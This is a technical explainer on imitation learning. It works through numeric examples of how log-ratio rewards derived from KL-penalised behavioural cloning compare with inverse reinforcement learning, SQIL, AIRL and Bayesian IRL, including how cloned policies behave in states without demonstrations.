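With several states, the reward IRL recovers also depends on where each action leads. Suppose a hall has two doors, and the demonstrator takes the left one 90% of the time. The left door leads to a room where the demonstrator again goes left 90% of the time, and the right door leads to a room where it goes left or right equally often. The task ends after one choice in either room. We set γ = 0.9 and keep the same temperatures as before.

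For the trained learner to match the demonstrator, IRL must use the log-ratio reward of a clone that goes left 75% of the time in the left room but only 73.1% in the hall. This reward gives the learner a positive net return in the left room and zero in the right one, which already makes the left door more attractive, so the reward in the hall must favour left slightly less.

A clone with a separate policy-space penalty in each state goes left 79% of the time in both places, regardless of where the doors lead. After training, the learner goes left 93.4% of the time in the room and 94.8% in the hall. The extra sharpening in the hall is small in this example, but it could build up over a longer task. Penalised cloning couldn't correct it, because it has no information about the dynamics. The example also gives the clone perfect data in every state, so it leaves out the covariate shift that the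 method is meant to fix.

### Useful shaping without the guarantee

Watson and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. After the proof, they conclude that penalised cloning "provides useful reward shaping from the game-theoretic perspective". This is more modest than their claim before the theorem, that regularisation "can play an equivalent role to the saddle-point optimization". In the one-state example, a penalty of suitable strength reduces the plain clone's overconfidence and raises the IRL score from 0.121 to 0.180, which supports the modest claim. The example doesn't support equivalence, because maximising the bound selects a different reward from IRL even when the bound is tight.

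The case for a log-ratio reward doesn't depend on the theorem, because the shaping argument applies to any accurate clone of a soft-optimal demonstrator, with or without a penalty. Scherer, Watson and colleagues rely on this argument alone. They fit the clone by maximum likelihood with no weight-space penalty, and note that β need not match α. On a simulated threading task, their method raised a large pretrained robot policy's success rate from 14% to 92%. This is evidence that the log-ratio can be a useful reward, but not that a KL penalty during cloning makes it useful.

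The optional reward refinement in the 2023 method resembles IRL more closely than penalised cloning does. It raises the reward on demonstrated actions and lowers it on the learner's. In the one-state example, the learner trained on the plain clone's reward goes left 98.8% of the time, more often than the demonstrator, so refinement lowers the reward for left. If the learner fully re-optimises after each reward update, refinement stops when the learner goes left 90% of the time and the reward corresponds to a 75% clone. This is the IRL solution, and reaching it requires samples of the learner's own behaviour.

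That endpoint assumes the fine-tuning penalty is measured from the uniform prior. If it is measured from an accurate clone, as in the deep-learning experiments, the learner already matches the demonstrator when the reward is zero. In an environment with one state, refinement would then remove the preference for left from the reward entirely. In a larger environment, the refined reward would mainly have to correct the clone's mistakes.

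## What does the reward say where there were no demonstrations?

The log-ratio compares the clone with the prior, so it has a value in every state, including states the demonstrator never reached. A learner correcting covariate shift spends time in those states, and the log-ratio there determines whether it returns to the states the demonstrator visited.

### The intended pattern

Watson and colleagues want the reward α log(q/p), where q is the cloned policy and p is the prior, to be zero or positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero for every action in states without demonstrations. The cloned policy produces this pattern if it follows the demonstrations where they exist and matches the prior elsewhere. If the policy is a table with one row per state, the rows without demonstrations can stay at the uniform prior.

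The rule for demonstrated actions has exceptions. If nine recordings go left and one goes right, right is a demonstrated action, but its reward under a uniform prior is −1.609. An action's reward is positive only if the clone gives it a higher probability than the prior does. The clone's average reward in a state is α KL(q‖p), which is never negative.

The log-ratio can also be zero in a state that the demonstrations cover well, which makes the state look unvisited. This happens in the rooms behind the two doors, where the demonstrator chose evenly among the actions.

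### Where the zeros come from

In a state the demonstrations never visit, the clone should equal the prior, so the reward is log(p/p) = 0. This zero comes from the choice of prior and carries no information about the demonstrator. Suppose a driver who found the car on the verge would steer back 99% of the time. An accurate clone would give a log-ratio of +0.683 for steering back and −3.912 for carrying on, but if the recordings never show the verge, both rewards are zero. Watson and colleagues justify the zeros on the grounds that "we have no data to inform action preference".

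The shaping theorem doesn't cover states without demonstrations, because it requires the clone to be accurate there. The reward with zeros there is a shaped version of an imaginary driver's reward. This driver drives normally on the road and steers at random on the verge. Training at β = α with a uniform prior reproduces that driver exactly.

### How zeros can guide the learner back

When β is less than α, demonstrated states become worth more than unvisited ones. With a uniform prior, the learner's best net return from a single step, or one-step soft value, is (α − β) R_k(q‖p), where R_k is the Rényi divergence of order k = α/β from the previous section. For a clone that goes left 90% of the time, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, this value is 0.247. In an unvisited state, q equals p, so the value is zero. It is also zero in every state when β = α.

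Suppose the learner is in an unvisited state with two actions, "return" and "stay". Returning leads to a demonstrated state that the learner never leaves, where the clone again has a 90/10 preference. At γ = 0.9, the demonstrated state is worth 0.247/(1 − 0.9) = 2.473. Both actions in the unvisited state have a reward of zero, so its soft value V satisfies

V = 0.5 log(0.5 exp(0.9 × 2.473/0.5) + 0.5 exp(0.9V/0.5))

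The solution is V = 2.080. Returning is therefore worth 0.9 × (2.473 − 2.080) = 0.354 more than staying. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives odds of 2.03 to 1, so the learner returns 67% of the time. At β = α both states are worth zero, and the learner returns 50% of the time.

The preference is mild because a learner that stays can return on the next step, so it loses little by waiting. If staying were permanent, it would return 98.8% of the time. The preference also weakens with distance. In a corridor of unvisited states where each action either moves one step closer or stays put, the learner moves closer 65% of the time when it is two steps away and 54% when it is ten steps away.

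Measuring the fine-tuning penalty relative to the clone, as in Watson and colleagues' deep-learning experiments, strengthens the pull. In the two-state example, the learner then returns 80% of the time at β = 0.5 and still 67% of the time at β = α.

The pull back towards demonstrated states is stronger where the demonstrator was more consistent. At α = 1 and β = 0.5, with a uniform prior, the one-step soft value is 0.020 for a 60/40 preference, 0.247 for 90/10 and 0.337 for 99/1. The learner is therefore drawn to states where the demonstrator's choices were predictable, which may not be the states that mattered most for the task. Returning may also be wrong. A driver with a burst tyre should stay on the verge, but the learner could not learn this from the recordings.

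Other methods create a similar incentive without a log-ratio. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), for example, gives a reward of +1 for a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. Demonstrated states then have higher value at any temperature, whereas the incentive from a log-ratio reward disappears at β = α under a uniform prior. But the clone is generally not optimal for SQIL's reward, so training can move the policy away from the demonstrator even in demonstrated states.

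### Tasks that end

The same incentive causes trouble in tasks that end on success, such as putting a nut on a peg. If demonstrated states give positive rewards, the robot can collect more reward by staying in them instead of finishing the task. For continuous actions, the rewards can be large. For example, if the clone's action has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, the log-ratio at the mean action is about 4.38 for α = 1, ignoring the function that squashes actions into their permitted range.

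Watson and colleagues deal with this by subtracting an upper limit on the reward, so that no step has a positive reward. In this example, the mean action would then have a reward of 0, and any action in an unvisited state would have a reward of −4.38. The differences between states are unchanged, so the reward still favours demonstrated states, but now it also favours finishing. This works when only success ends the episode. If a crash ended it too, a learner stuck in unvisited states could avoid further negative rewards by crashing.

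### Networks that are confident far from the data

A neural network's behaviour in unvisited states depends on how it extrapolates, because it has no separate rows for them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the property behind this result, which is that the network eventually becomes a single affine function as an input is scaled up. The gap between the scores for two actions can then grow in proportion to the distance. If the gap is 2.197 at the edge of the data (a 90/10 preference) and grows by 1 per unit of distance, then ten units out the network picks its preferred action with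 probability 99.9995%.

For continuous control, Watson and colleagues found that ordinary policies typically choose actions at the limits of the allowed range when they are away from the demonstrations. The network's output grows as it extrapolates, and the tanh function that keeps actions in range then pushes them to one end of it. In *Sample-Efficient Online Imitation Learning using Pretrained Behavioural Cloning Policies*, Watson and Peters saw similarly undefined behaviour in normalising flows and diffusion models, which are richer kinds of policy.

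*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for a less extreme kind of extrapolation. The researchers tested image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually moved towards the best constant prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For a classifier, this is the overall frequency of each label. They traced the effect to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller internal features, so that the network's fixed bias terms determine the output.

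A clone that extrapolated this way would fall back on how often the demonstrator took each action overall. If the demonstrator went left in 70% of all recordings, the log-ratio in an unfamiliar state would be +0.336 for left and −0.511 for right. These values are closer to zero than a confident network's, but they still favour left for no good reason.

The next table repeats the two-state example with different clones in the unvisited state. The demonstrated state, the temperatures and the uniform prior used for the penalty are unchanged.

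| Clone returns | Reward for returning | Reward for staying | Learner returns after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the prior) | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 70% | +0.336 | −0.511 | 89% |
| 30% | −0.511 | +0.336 | 33% |
| 99% | +0.683 | −3.912 | 99.99% |
| 1% | −3.912 | +0.683 | 0.002% |

When the clone returns only 1% of the time, the unvisited state has a soft value of 3.37, compared with 2.47 for the demonstrated state. A learner would then seek out the unvisited state.

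Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are chosen to fool the network. Reinforcement learning is closer to the adversarial case than to random corruption, because it pushes the learner towards states with high reward, including states where the reward is high by mistake.

### Collapsing variance

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, examined how cloned policies behave away from the demonstrations. They trained neural networks to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero elsewhere, so it was lowest where the policy had no data. It kept shrinking there as training went on.

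Their learner had a reward from the environment and used the clone only as the reference for a KL penalty. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gradient of the clone's log-probability with respect to the action is

−(a − μ)/σ²

An action 0.1 away from the clone's mean has a gradient of size 10 if the variance is 0.01, and 100 if it is 0.001. Rudner and colleagues proved that the gradients used to train the learner grow without limit as the variance goes to zero. The KL penalty then pulls the learner hard towards the clone's mean in the states where that mean is least reliable.

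To test this, they fixed the clone's mean at a function that reached 60% of the best performance on simulated walking robots, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. With smaller variances, the KL penalty and gradients exploded, and returns were lower or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

The door-task experiment kept the mean the same and changed only how the variance was calculated, so any difference between the trained learners must come from the variance. The mean alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from neural-network methods, including ensembles, the trained learner succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, which grow away from the data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

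Several simpler remedies did not work. The neural-network policies already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards a poor mean. Rewarding the clone for randomness helped a little, but left the variance higher near the demonstrations than away from them, with isolated patches of high variance elsewhere. Ensembles prevented the collapse only in some regions.

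Rudner and colleagues also tried weight decay, which can take the same form as the weight-space KL. It did not correct the variance away from the data, and strong weight decay worsened the fit to the demonstrations. This is evidence that a penalty on the weights does not by itself produce the zeros. Pulling an ordinary network's weights towards zero doesn't pull its policy towards uniform, because small weights don't represent a uniform policy.

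The problem may be worse for a log-ratio reward. When the fine-tuning penalty is measured from the clone, log q has weight α in the reward and β in the penalty, for a total of α + β. Again with α = 1 and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, a clone with a variance of 0.001 in an unvisited state gives a log-ratio of +3.2 at its mean and −122 at an action 0.5 away, although both values should be zero.

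A Gaussian process needs more computation than a neural network. On a simulated running robot with 15,000 recorded steps, each training epoch took 46.5 seconds with a Gaussian process and 12 with a neural network. The computation needed to evaluate the clone grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. On the same robot, though, a Gaussian process fitted to one demonstration of 1,000 steps led to returns as good as one fitted to all 15 demonstrations.

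### Stationary policies

Watson and colleagues wanted a neural network that behaves like a Gaussian process away from the data. They used stationarity, meaning that the prior distribution over actions is the same at every input and the correlation between the actions at two inputs depends only on how far apart the inputs are.

In their policy, each action dimension is a randomly weighted sum of state features φ(s), squashed with tanh. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the sum has mean μᵀφ(s) and variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s). What the clone learns in one state carries over to another in proportion to the overlap between their features. If an unfamiliar state has features orthogonal to those of every recorded state, training leaves the policy there at its prior. This holds even without a penalty on the weights, because gradient descent with fixed features changes μ only in directions spanned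 by the recorded states' features.

Periodic activation functions, such as sine or triangle waves, make the overlap shrink with distance. Each feature oscillates at its own random frequency. Nearby inputs are at similar points in every cycle, but distant inputs are at unrelated points, so the products of their features average out to about zero. With normally distributed frequencies, the overlap at distance r is exp(−r²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at 3. If a single recording fixes the unsquashed action at 1.5 and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the clone has mean 0.91 and variance 0.63 at a distance of 1, and mean 0.02 and variance 0.9999 at 3.

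Meronen, Trapp and Solin derived these activations in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021), and noted that standard ones, including ReLU and sigmoid, lack this property. Another option is to train the prior over weights to imitate a Gaussian process, but *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that such priors can fail outside the range of the training inputs unless the activations are periodic.

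The zeros are approximate. A finite layer doesn't average out completely, so with 256 random cosine features the overlap between distant inputs still fluctuates by about 0.06. The prior also may not be exactly uniform. If the unsquashed action is normal with variance 1, squashing it gives a log-ratio of −0.23 at an action of 0 and +0.35 at 0.9, even where the clone has fully returned to its prior.

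The last reason is that the network measures distance between its internal features rather than between the states themselves. Distances become less meaningful in high dimensions, so Watson and colleagues compress the state to a small number of features before the periodic layer, 12 in their walking-robot experiments. If the compression maps the verge to nearly the same features as the road, the clone's uncertainty will be about the same on both, whatever activation the next layer uses. Other researchers constrain the earlier layers to keep different inputs apart, but Watson and colleagues found this unnecessary. They also train the random frequencies, which the theory treats as fixed, because the clone otherwise underfitted.

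Watson and Peters found that stationary features also reduced the problem in normalising flows and diffusion models. But computing a log-ratio reward requires the probability of each action, which standard diffusion models don't provide directly.

### Refining the reward

The other remedy is Watson and colleagues' optional refinement step, which corrects the reward while the learner trains. It restores the zeros by applying a penalty of r − 1 + exp(−r) to each of the learner's own samples, where r is the sample's reward. The penalty is smallest at r = 0 and increases in both directions, reaching 0.19 at r = 0.683 and 45 at r = −3.912. In a state that only the learner visits, no demonstrations offset the penalty, so the best reward is zero for every action. If the objective simply subtracted the learner's reward instead, it would have no such minimum, and training would keep lowering the reward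 for whatever action the learner took.

Watson and colleagues illustrate this on a one-dimensional problem with states sampled evenly across the range. An ordinary network began with strongly positive and negative rewards in arbitrary places away from the data, and refinement made these rewards more uniform. Refinement changed the stationary policy less because it was already close to the intended pattern.

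In a real task, the samples come from the states the learner has visited, so refinement corrects some mistakes more readily than others. The learner is drawn to states whose reward is too high and collects the samples that lower it, but it avoids states whose reward is too low, so those errors can persist. In the table above, for example, a learner that avoided the "return" action would rarely generate the samples needed to correct that action's reward of −3.912.

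Refinement also brings back the minimax step that deriving the reward from the clone was supposed to avoid. The reward is again updated to separate the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour while the learner is trained to maximise it. Starting from the clone's reward instead of a random one should make the early stages more stable, but after the first update the clone is no longer guaranteed to be optimal for the reward. Scherer and colleagues keep the reward fixed after cloning. They also fit the clone without a weight-space penalty, so they rely on the stationary architecture alone to keep the reward near zero in unfamiliar states.

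## Do other ways of regularising cloning recover a reward?

The weight-space penalty that Watson and colleagues add to cloning does not depend on where an action leads. Other researchers have tried penalties that do, mostly by treating a classifier's outputs as long-term values and working out which reward would produce them.

### The reward implied by a classifier

A classifier trained to clone a demonstrator gives each action a score Q(s, a), which it converts to a probability q(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)). Treating the scores as soft Q values at temperature 1, with V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), gives an implied reward:

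r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')]

Sets of scores, read as soft Q values, correspond one-to-one with rewards. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2017) shows that imitation and IRL can be defined as equivalent problems. The proof uses the same correspondence for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a maximum over actions replaces V.

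So any cloned classifier already defines a reward, but only up to shaping. Adding c(s) to every score in state s leaves the policy unchanged, so something other than the cloning loss has to determine c.

One option is to normalise the rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) clone first and then find c by repeated regression on the observed next states, using roughly log n regressions for n observations. If the rewards in each state must average zero over the actions, then in the building with two doors the reward is +1.099 for the left door, −1.099 for the right door and 0 for the prize room.

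### Penalising large rewards

A penalty on the implied reward also chooses c, and can change the policy at the same time. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, minimise

E_D[maxₐ(Q(s, a) + l(a)) − Q(s, a_D)] + λ E_P[|Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ' Q(s', a')|]

Here a_D is the demonstrated action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The first term is a cloning loss that is zero when the demonstrated action scores at least 1 higher than every other action. The second term is the average absolute value of the implied reward over P, a set of recorded transitions that includes the demonstrations and can include transitions from any other policy.

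The case for this penalty is heuristic. In earlier work, the same researchers found that classifiers do well when rewards are frequent and IRL does better when they are sparse, so they assumed sparse rewards. The objective is not convex, and their training method, which adds up small decision trees, may not find the best solution.

Sparsity alone doesn't determine which action gets the nonzero reward. Suppose the demonstrator always goes left on the road, both actions lead back to the road, and γ = 0.9. Scores of 0 for left and −1 for right imply rewards of 0 and −1. Scores of 10 for left and 9 for right imply rewards of +1 and 0. Both solutions have zero cloning loss and one nonzero reward.

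The two solutions differ on the verge, where the car can return to the road or stay. If the implied rewards there are zero, the second solution gives "return" a score of 9 and "stay" 8.1, so the car returns. The first solution gives both actions 0. The second solution has a lower penalty only if P contains more right turns than left turns from the road, which can't happen if P contains only demonstrations.

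Piot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with five demonstrations per dataset and λ = 0.1. It beat the same classifier without the penalty, and by a large margin once they added 100 trajectories of ten random actions each. With 30 trees, it then matched SCIRL, an IRL method that used 3,645 features. On 100 randomly generated problems, it did slightly better than unpenalised classification with demonstrations alone and clearly better with random transitions added. These problems suited the method because a tenth of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the policy's return but did not compare the implied reward with the true one.

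### SQIL as penalised cloning

Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL's constant rewards, +1 for demonstrated transitions and 0 for the learner's own, from cloning with a squared penalty on the implied reward:

minimise over Q: −E_D[log q(a|s)] + λ E[(Q(s, a) − γV(s'))²]

The second average covers both the demonstrations and transitions that the learner collects. For one demonstrated step, write x = Q(s, a) − γV(s'). The cloning loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), which equals −x + V(s) − γV(s'). Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

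λ(x − 1/(2λ))² − 1/(4λ) + V(s) − γV(s')

The cloning term therefore moves the target reward for a demonstrated transition from 0 to 1/(2λ), which is 1 when λ = 0.5. The learner's own transitions have no cloning term, so their target stays at 0. If γ = 1 and the recording ends in a state of value zero, the remaining V terms cancel except for V(s₀), the value of the starting state, which SQIL omits. At γ = 0.99, 1% of the value of every later state also remains.

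When the penalised cloning objective includes the V(s₀) term, it is the regularised game at equal temperatures with a penalty on large rewards. Without that term, nothing adjusts the reward to reproduce the demonstrator's action frequencies. For example, suppose the demonstrator always goes left and both actions lead back to the same state. A reward of 1 for going left makes the learner go left only 73% of the time. The learner's own left turns receive a reward of 0, so as they accumulate, the effective reward for going left can fall to 0.5, and the learner goes left 62% of the time.

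Omitting V(s₀) nevertheless helped in the Lunar Lander game. Reddy and colleagues trained learners from the usual starting position and, separately, from one that never appeared in the demonstrations. The table shows the best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Method | New starting position | Usual starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 7% | 93% |
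| Cloning with the squared penalty | 66% | 89% |
| SQIL | 89% | 88% |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 41% | 84% |
| SQIL with extra transitions from a random policy | 47% | 82% |
| SQIL with demonstrations only | 12% | 87% |

Setting γ to zero removes the next state from the penalty, so that it penalises only the size of the scores. This more than halves SQIL's success rate from the new position. Using only the demonstrations' transitions lowers the success rate to 12%, close to a random policy's 10%. Most of the benefit came from transitions in states the demonstrator had not covered, and the benefit was larger when the learner's own policy collected them.

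SQIL assigns rewards by a fixed rule, so it doesn't recover the demonstrator's reward. Reddy and colleagues leave recovering it to future work. The penalised cloning method that SQIL came from does imply a reward, but its penalty favours small rewards.

### When transitions are random

Both penalties use one observed next state in place of the average over next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that squaring such an estimate adds a term for the variance of the next state's value. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10, and its score is 4.5. At γ = 0.9 the implied reward is zero, but each observed transition gives +4.5 or −4.5, so the average squared penalty is 20.25. Training can reduce the penalty by making the two states' values more alike, even if one state is much better than the other.

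The absolute penalty averages 4.5 in this example. Piot and colleagues point out that, given enough data, their estimate is never smaller than the intended penalty. A small estimate therefore guarantees small rewards, but the extra term still distorts the scores.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* also minimises a cloning loss together with a squared error in the values, without estimating transition probabilities. Correcting the bias that variance adds to the squared error turns the problem into a minimax one, which is the kind of optimisation that penalised cloning was meant to avoid.

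### A distribution over rewards

A Bayesian version starts with a prior p(r) over rewards and asks which rewards remain plausible after seeing the demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approximate that posterior with a simpler distribution h(r), using the standard bound

log p(D) ≥ E_h[log p(D|r)] − KL(h(r)‖p(r))

The first term on the right is the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, averaged over rewards drawn from h. The left-hand side is the log evidence, which is the log of the demonstrations' average probability under the prior. The gap between the two sides is the KL from h to the true posterior.

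This use of a lower bound differs from Watson and colleagues'. The log evidence doesn't depend on h, so raising the bound always brings h closer to the posterior, but the tied objective changes with the clone, so raising a bound on it doesn't necessarily tighten the bound.

Suppose only two rewards are possible, and they are equally likely. The demonstrator goes left 80% of the time under the first and 20% of the time under the second. After a single recording of "left", the log evidence is log 0.5 = −0.693, and the posterior probability of the first reward is 0.8. The bound equals −0.693 when h assigns 0.8 to the first reward, and −0.916 when h assigns it 0.5 or 1.

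Computing the likelihood exactly requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every reward drawn from h. Chan and van der Schaar instead train a second network that supplies the scores Q, and maximise the sum over the demonstrations of

log q(a|s) − KL(h(r)‖p(r)) + λ log h(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a'))

where a' is the next recorded action. The last term ties the two networks together by making the implied reward likely under h.

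Chan and van der Schaar call joint optimisation "theoretically suspect" because a Q function corresponds to a single reward, not a distribution over rewards. Joint optimisation also means that the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence. Without the last term, h could stay at the prior while the probability of "left" under the scores approached 1. In the example, the objective would then be close to 0, well above the log evidence of −0.693. The last term discourages this but does not restore the guarantee.

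The KL here is also different from a weight-space KL. If the prior for each reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the mean of h equals the implied reward, the KL becomes

½(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a'))² + a term that depends only on the variance of h

This is again a squared penalty on the implied reward. Suppose a demonstrated action scores 2 and γ = 0.9. If the next recorded action also scores 2, the implied reward is 0.2 and the squared term is 0.02. If the next action scores 0, the implied reward is 2 and the squared term is 2. A weight-space KL is the same in both cases.

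Chan and van der Schaar tested their method on intensive-care records, predicting whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. The method had the highest accuracy and average precision of those compared, but the differences were small. Across the seven policies, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) ranged from 0.904 to 0.920. This test measures agreement with the clinicians, which plain cloning already optimises.

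A new policy trained on the reward did nearly as well as the original policy, which is better evidence about the reward. In a small grid world with a known reward, the standard deviation of h was highest in places the demonstrator rarely visited. The log-ratio reward has no such measure of uncertainty.

### The bound inside adversarial IRL

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* starts from occupancy matching instead of cloning, and minimises the reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_D). Arenz and Neumann train the learner on a reward fixed at its previous policy π₀,

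r₀(s, a) = log(ρ_D(s, a)/ρ_π₀(s, a)) + log π₀(a|s)

with an entropy bonus. Writing each occupancy as a state frequency times an action probability gives

r₀(s, a) = log π_D(a|s) + log(ρ_D(s)/ρ_π₀(s))

With a uniform prior and α = 1, the first term is the log-ratio reward of a perfect clone, up to a constant. The second term corrects for the states the learner visits. If the demonstrator spends 1% of its discounted time on the verge and the learner spends 49.7% there, the correction is +0.68 on the road and −3.91 on the verge. When the learner's state frequencies match the demonstrator's, the correction is zero and only the perfect clone's reward remains.

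Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL learns exactly this reward. Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier, but the classifier's output has the form f(s, a) − log π₀(a|s). The best classifier outputs log(ρ_D/ρ_π₀), so f must equal r₀. The original justification for AIRL linked it to maximum-likelihood IRL, but Arenz and Neumann find that the two methods' gradients agree only after the learner has matched the demonstrator.

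They also argue that r₀ gives a lower bound on the negative reverse KL, so any policy that improves on π₀ under r₀ must reduce the divergence, however large the change. But their printed derivation multiplies the penalty for changing the policy by 1−γ. With that factor, the objective exceeds the negative reverse KL by KL(ρ_π(s)‖ρ_π₀(s)), so it is an upper bound rather than a lower one.

Suppose two doors lead to rooms that the learner never leaves, and γ = 0.9. The demonstrator picks each door half the time, while the learner picks left 90% of the time, so the reverse KL is 0.368. If the learner switches to always going right, the printed objective rises from −0.368 to 1.379, but the reverse KL also rises, to 0.693. Removing the factor makes the penalty ten times as strong and restores the bound, and the best policy is then to pick each door half the time. AIRL learns r₀, but its standard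 entropy bonus does not provide the guarantee for large policy changes.

*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting Imitation Learning without Policy Optimization* links the reward and policy more closely. It builds the classifier from the previous policy and a new, trainable one, so training the classifier produces the learner's next policy without a separate reinforcement learning step.

### Penalising distance from the clone

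*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes that the environment supplies the true reward. It clones the demonstrator and then maximises

E_π[r] − λ KL_traj(π‖q)

where KL_traj adds up the KL from the clone q over an episode of H steps. The penalty adds λ log q to the true reward, along with an entropy bonus, so the clone acts as an extra source of reward.

Its guarantee has a short proof. The demonstrator's own policy is one candidate, and its penalised return is its true return minus λ KL_traj(π_D‖q). The trained policy's penalised return is at most ε below the best possible, and its true return is at least as high as its penalised return. The trained policy therefore falls short of the demonstrator by at most

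ε + λ KL_traj(π_D‖q)

If the clone's KL is 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces return by at most 0.05. A clone with a KL of 0.01 allows λ = 5 for the same maximum reduction, and a stronger penalty makes the remaining learning easier. If the demonstrator is within ε/2 of optimal, finding a policy within ε of optimal takes on the order of H⁶S³A²/(Nε²) episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon and S, A and N are the numbers of states, actions and demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves this bound.

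The cloning step has a penalty of its own, Σₐ log(1/q(a|s)) in every state. Up to a constant, this is A times the KL from a uniform policy to the clone, so the method does include KL-regularised cloning, with the KL in the opposite direction from the game's penalty. For a table of states, the solution is

q(a|s) = (N(s, a) + 1)/(N(s) + A)

where N counts the recordings. Ten left turns and no right turns give 91.7% and 8.3%, so the log-ratio rewards are +0.606 and −1.792 instead of minus infinity for right. In a state with no recordings the clone is uniform. This produces the pattern that Watson and colleagues want, but the proof uses the penalty only to keep the clone's KL finite.

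### Which penalties use the dynamics

| Method | What it penalises | Transitions it uses | What the argument establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | KL between weight distributions | None while cloning | Lower bound on the tied objective |
| Piot and colleagues, 2014 | Absolute implied reward | Recorded, from any policy | Heuristic |
| Reddy and colleagues' penalised cloning | Squared implied reward | Demonstrations and the learner's own | Equality with SQIL plus V(s₀), at γ = 1 |
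| Chan and van der Schaar | KL between reward distributions | Demonstrations only | Lower bound on the log evidence, lost in the practical version |
| Arenz and Neumann | Change from the previous policy | The learner's own, in AIRL | Equality for AIRL's reward; a bound if the penalty is rescaled |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | KL from the clone | The learner's own, with true rewards | Limit on lost return; recovers no reward |

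Penalised cloning with a weight-space KL would produce the same policy and log-ratio reward if the recorded states and actions stayed the same but the actions led somewhere else. Every other method in the table could give a different result. Transitions from the demonstrations alone may still add little, as they did for SQIL from a new starting position. Logged transitions from a poor policy can help even when nobody can run the learner. For example, Piot and colleagues got their clearest gains from random actions. Cloning can't use such logs, because it would copy the random actions too.

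## What do the experiments show about the claim?

Watson and colleagues gathered a lot of evidence on whether training on the log-ratio reward improves on the clone that the reward came from. They gathered very little on whether the KL penalty during cloning makes that reward better, because they never compared clones fitted with different penalties.

### Two small problems with known dynamics

The simplest tests use problems small enough to store the policy in a table, so neural network errors can't affect the results. In the "dense" problem, the learner can start in any state and there are four goals. The "sparse" problem has one starting state, one goal and one forbidden state with a large negative reward. Watson and colleagues trained every method with the true dynamics and no wind, then tested the policies again with a wind that disturbs movement in every state. The windy scores therefore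 measure how well a policy performs when pushed off course.

The classifier in the table below is a simple baseline whose reward only separates demonstrated state-action pairs from all others. PPIL is related to IQ-Learn but keeps an explicit reward.

| Method | Dense | Dense, windy | Sparse | Sparse, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |
| Cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
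| Classifier | 0.249 | 0.103 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.251 | 0.111 | 1.131 | 0.036 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| PPIL | 0.229 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Log-ratio reward | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |

In the sparse problem, cloning matches the expert without wind but scores only 0.002 with it. The log-ratio reward scores 0.044 with wind, or 85% of the expert's score, so it corrects most of the covariate shift it is meant to correct. However, the classifier also scores 0.044. A learner in this problem seems to need some incentive to return to the demonstrations, and the exact values of the log-ratio add no measurable benefit.

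On the dense problem, the log-ratio reward does slightly better than the classifier reward. Without wind, the log-ratio closes 86% of the gap between the clone and the expert, and the classifier closes 74%. With wind, the figures are 57% and 46%, and maximum-entropy IRL does best with 68%. These differences are small, and the table has no error bars.

Watson and colleagues also report that the log-ratio produced value functions similar to GAIL's. This is some direct evidence that the reward guides a learner much as the game's reward does. The paper gives no results for other penalty strengths, so this is not evidence about the penalty.

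### Walking robots, a robot hand and human demonstrations

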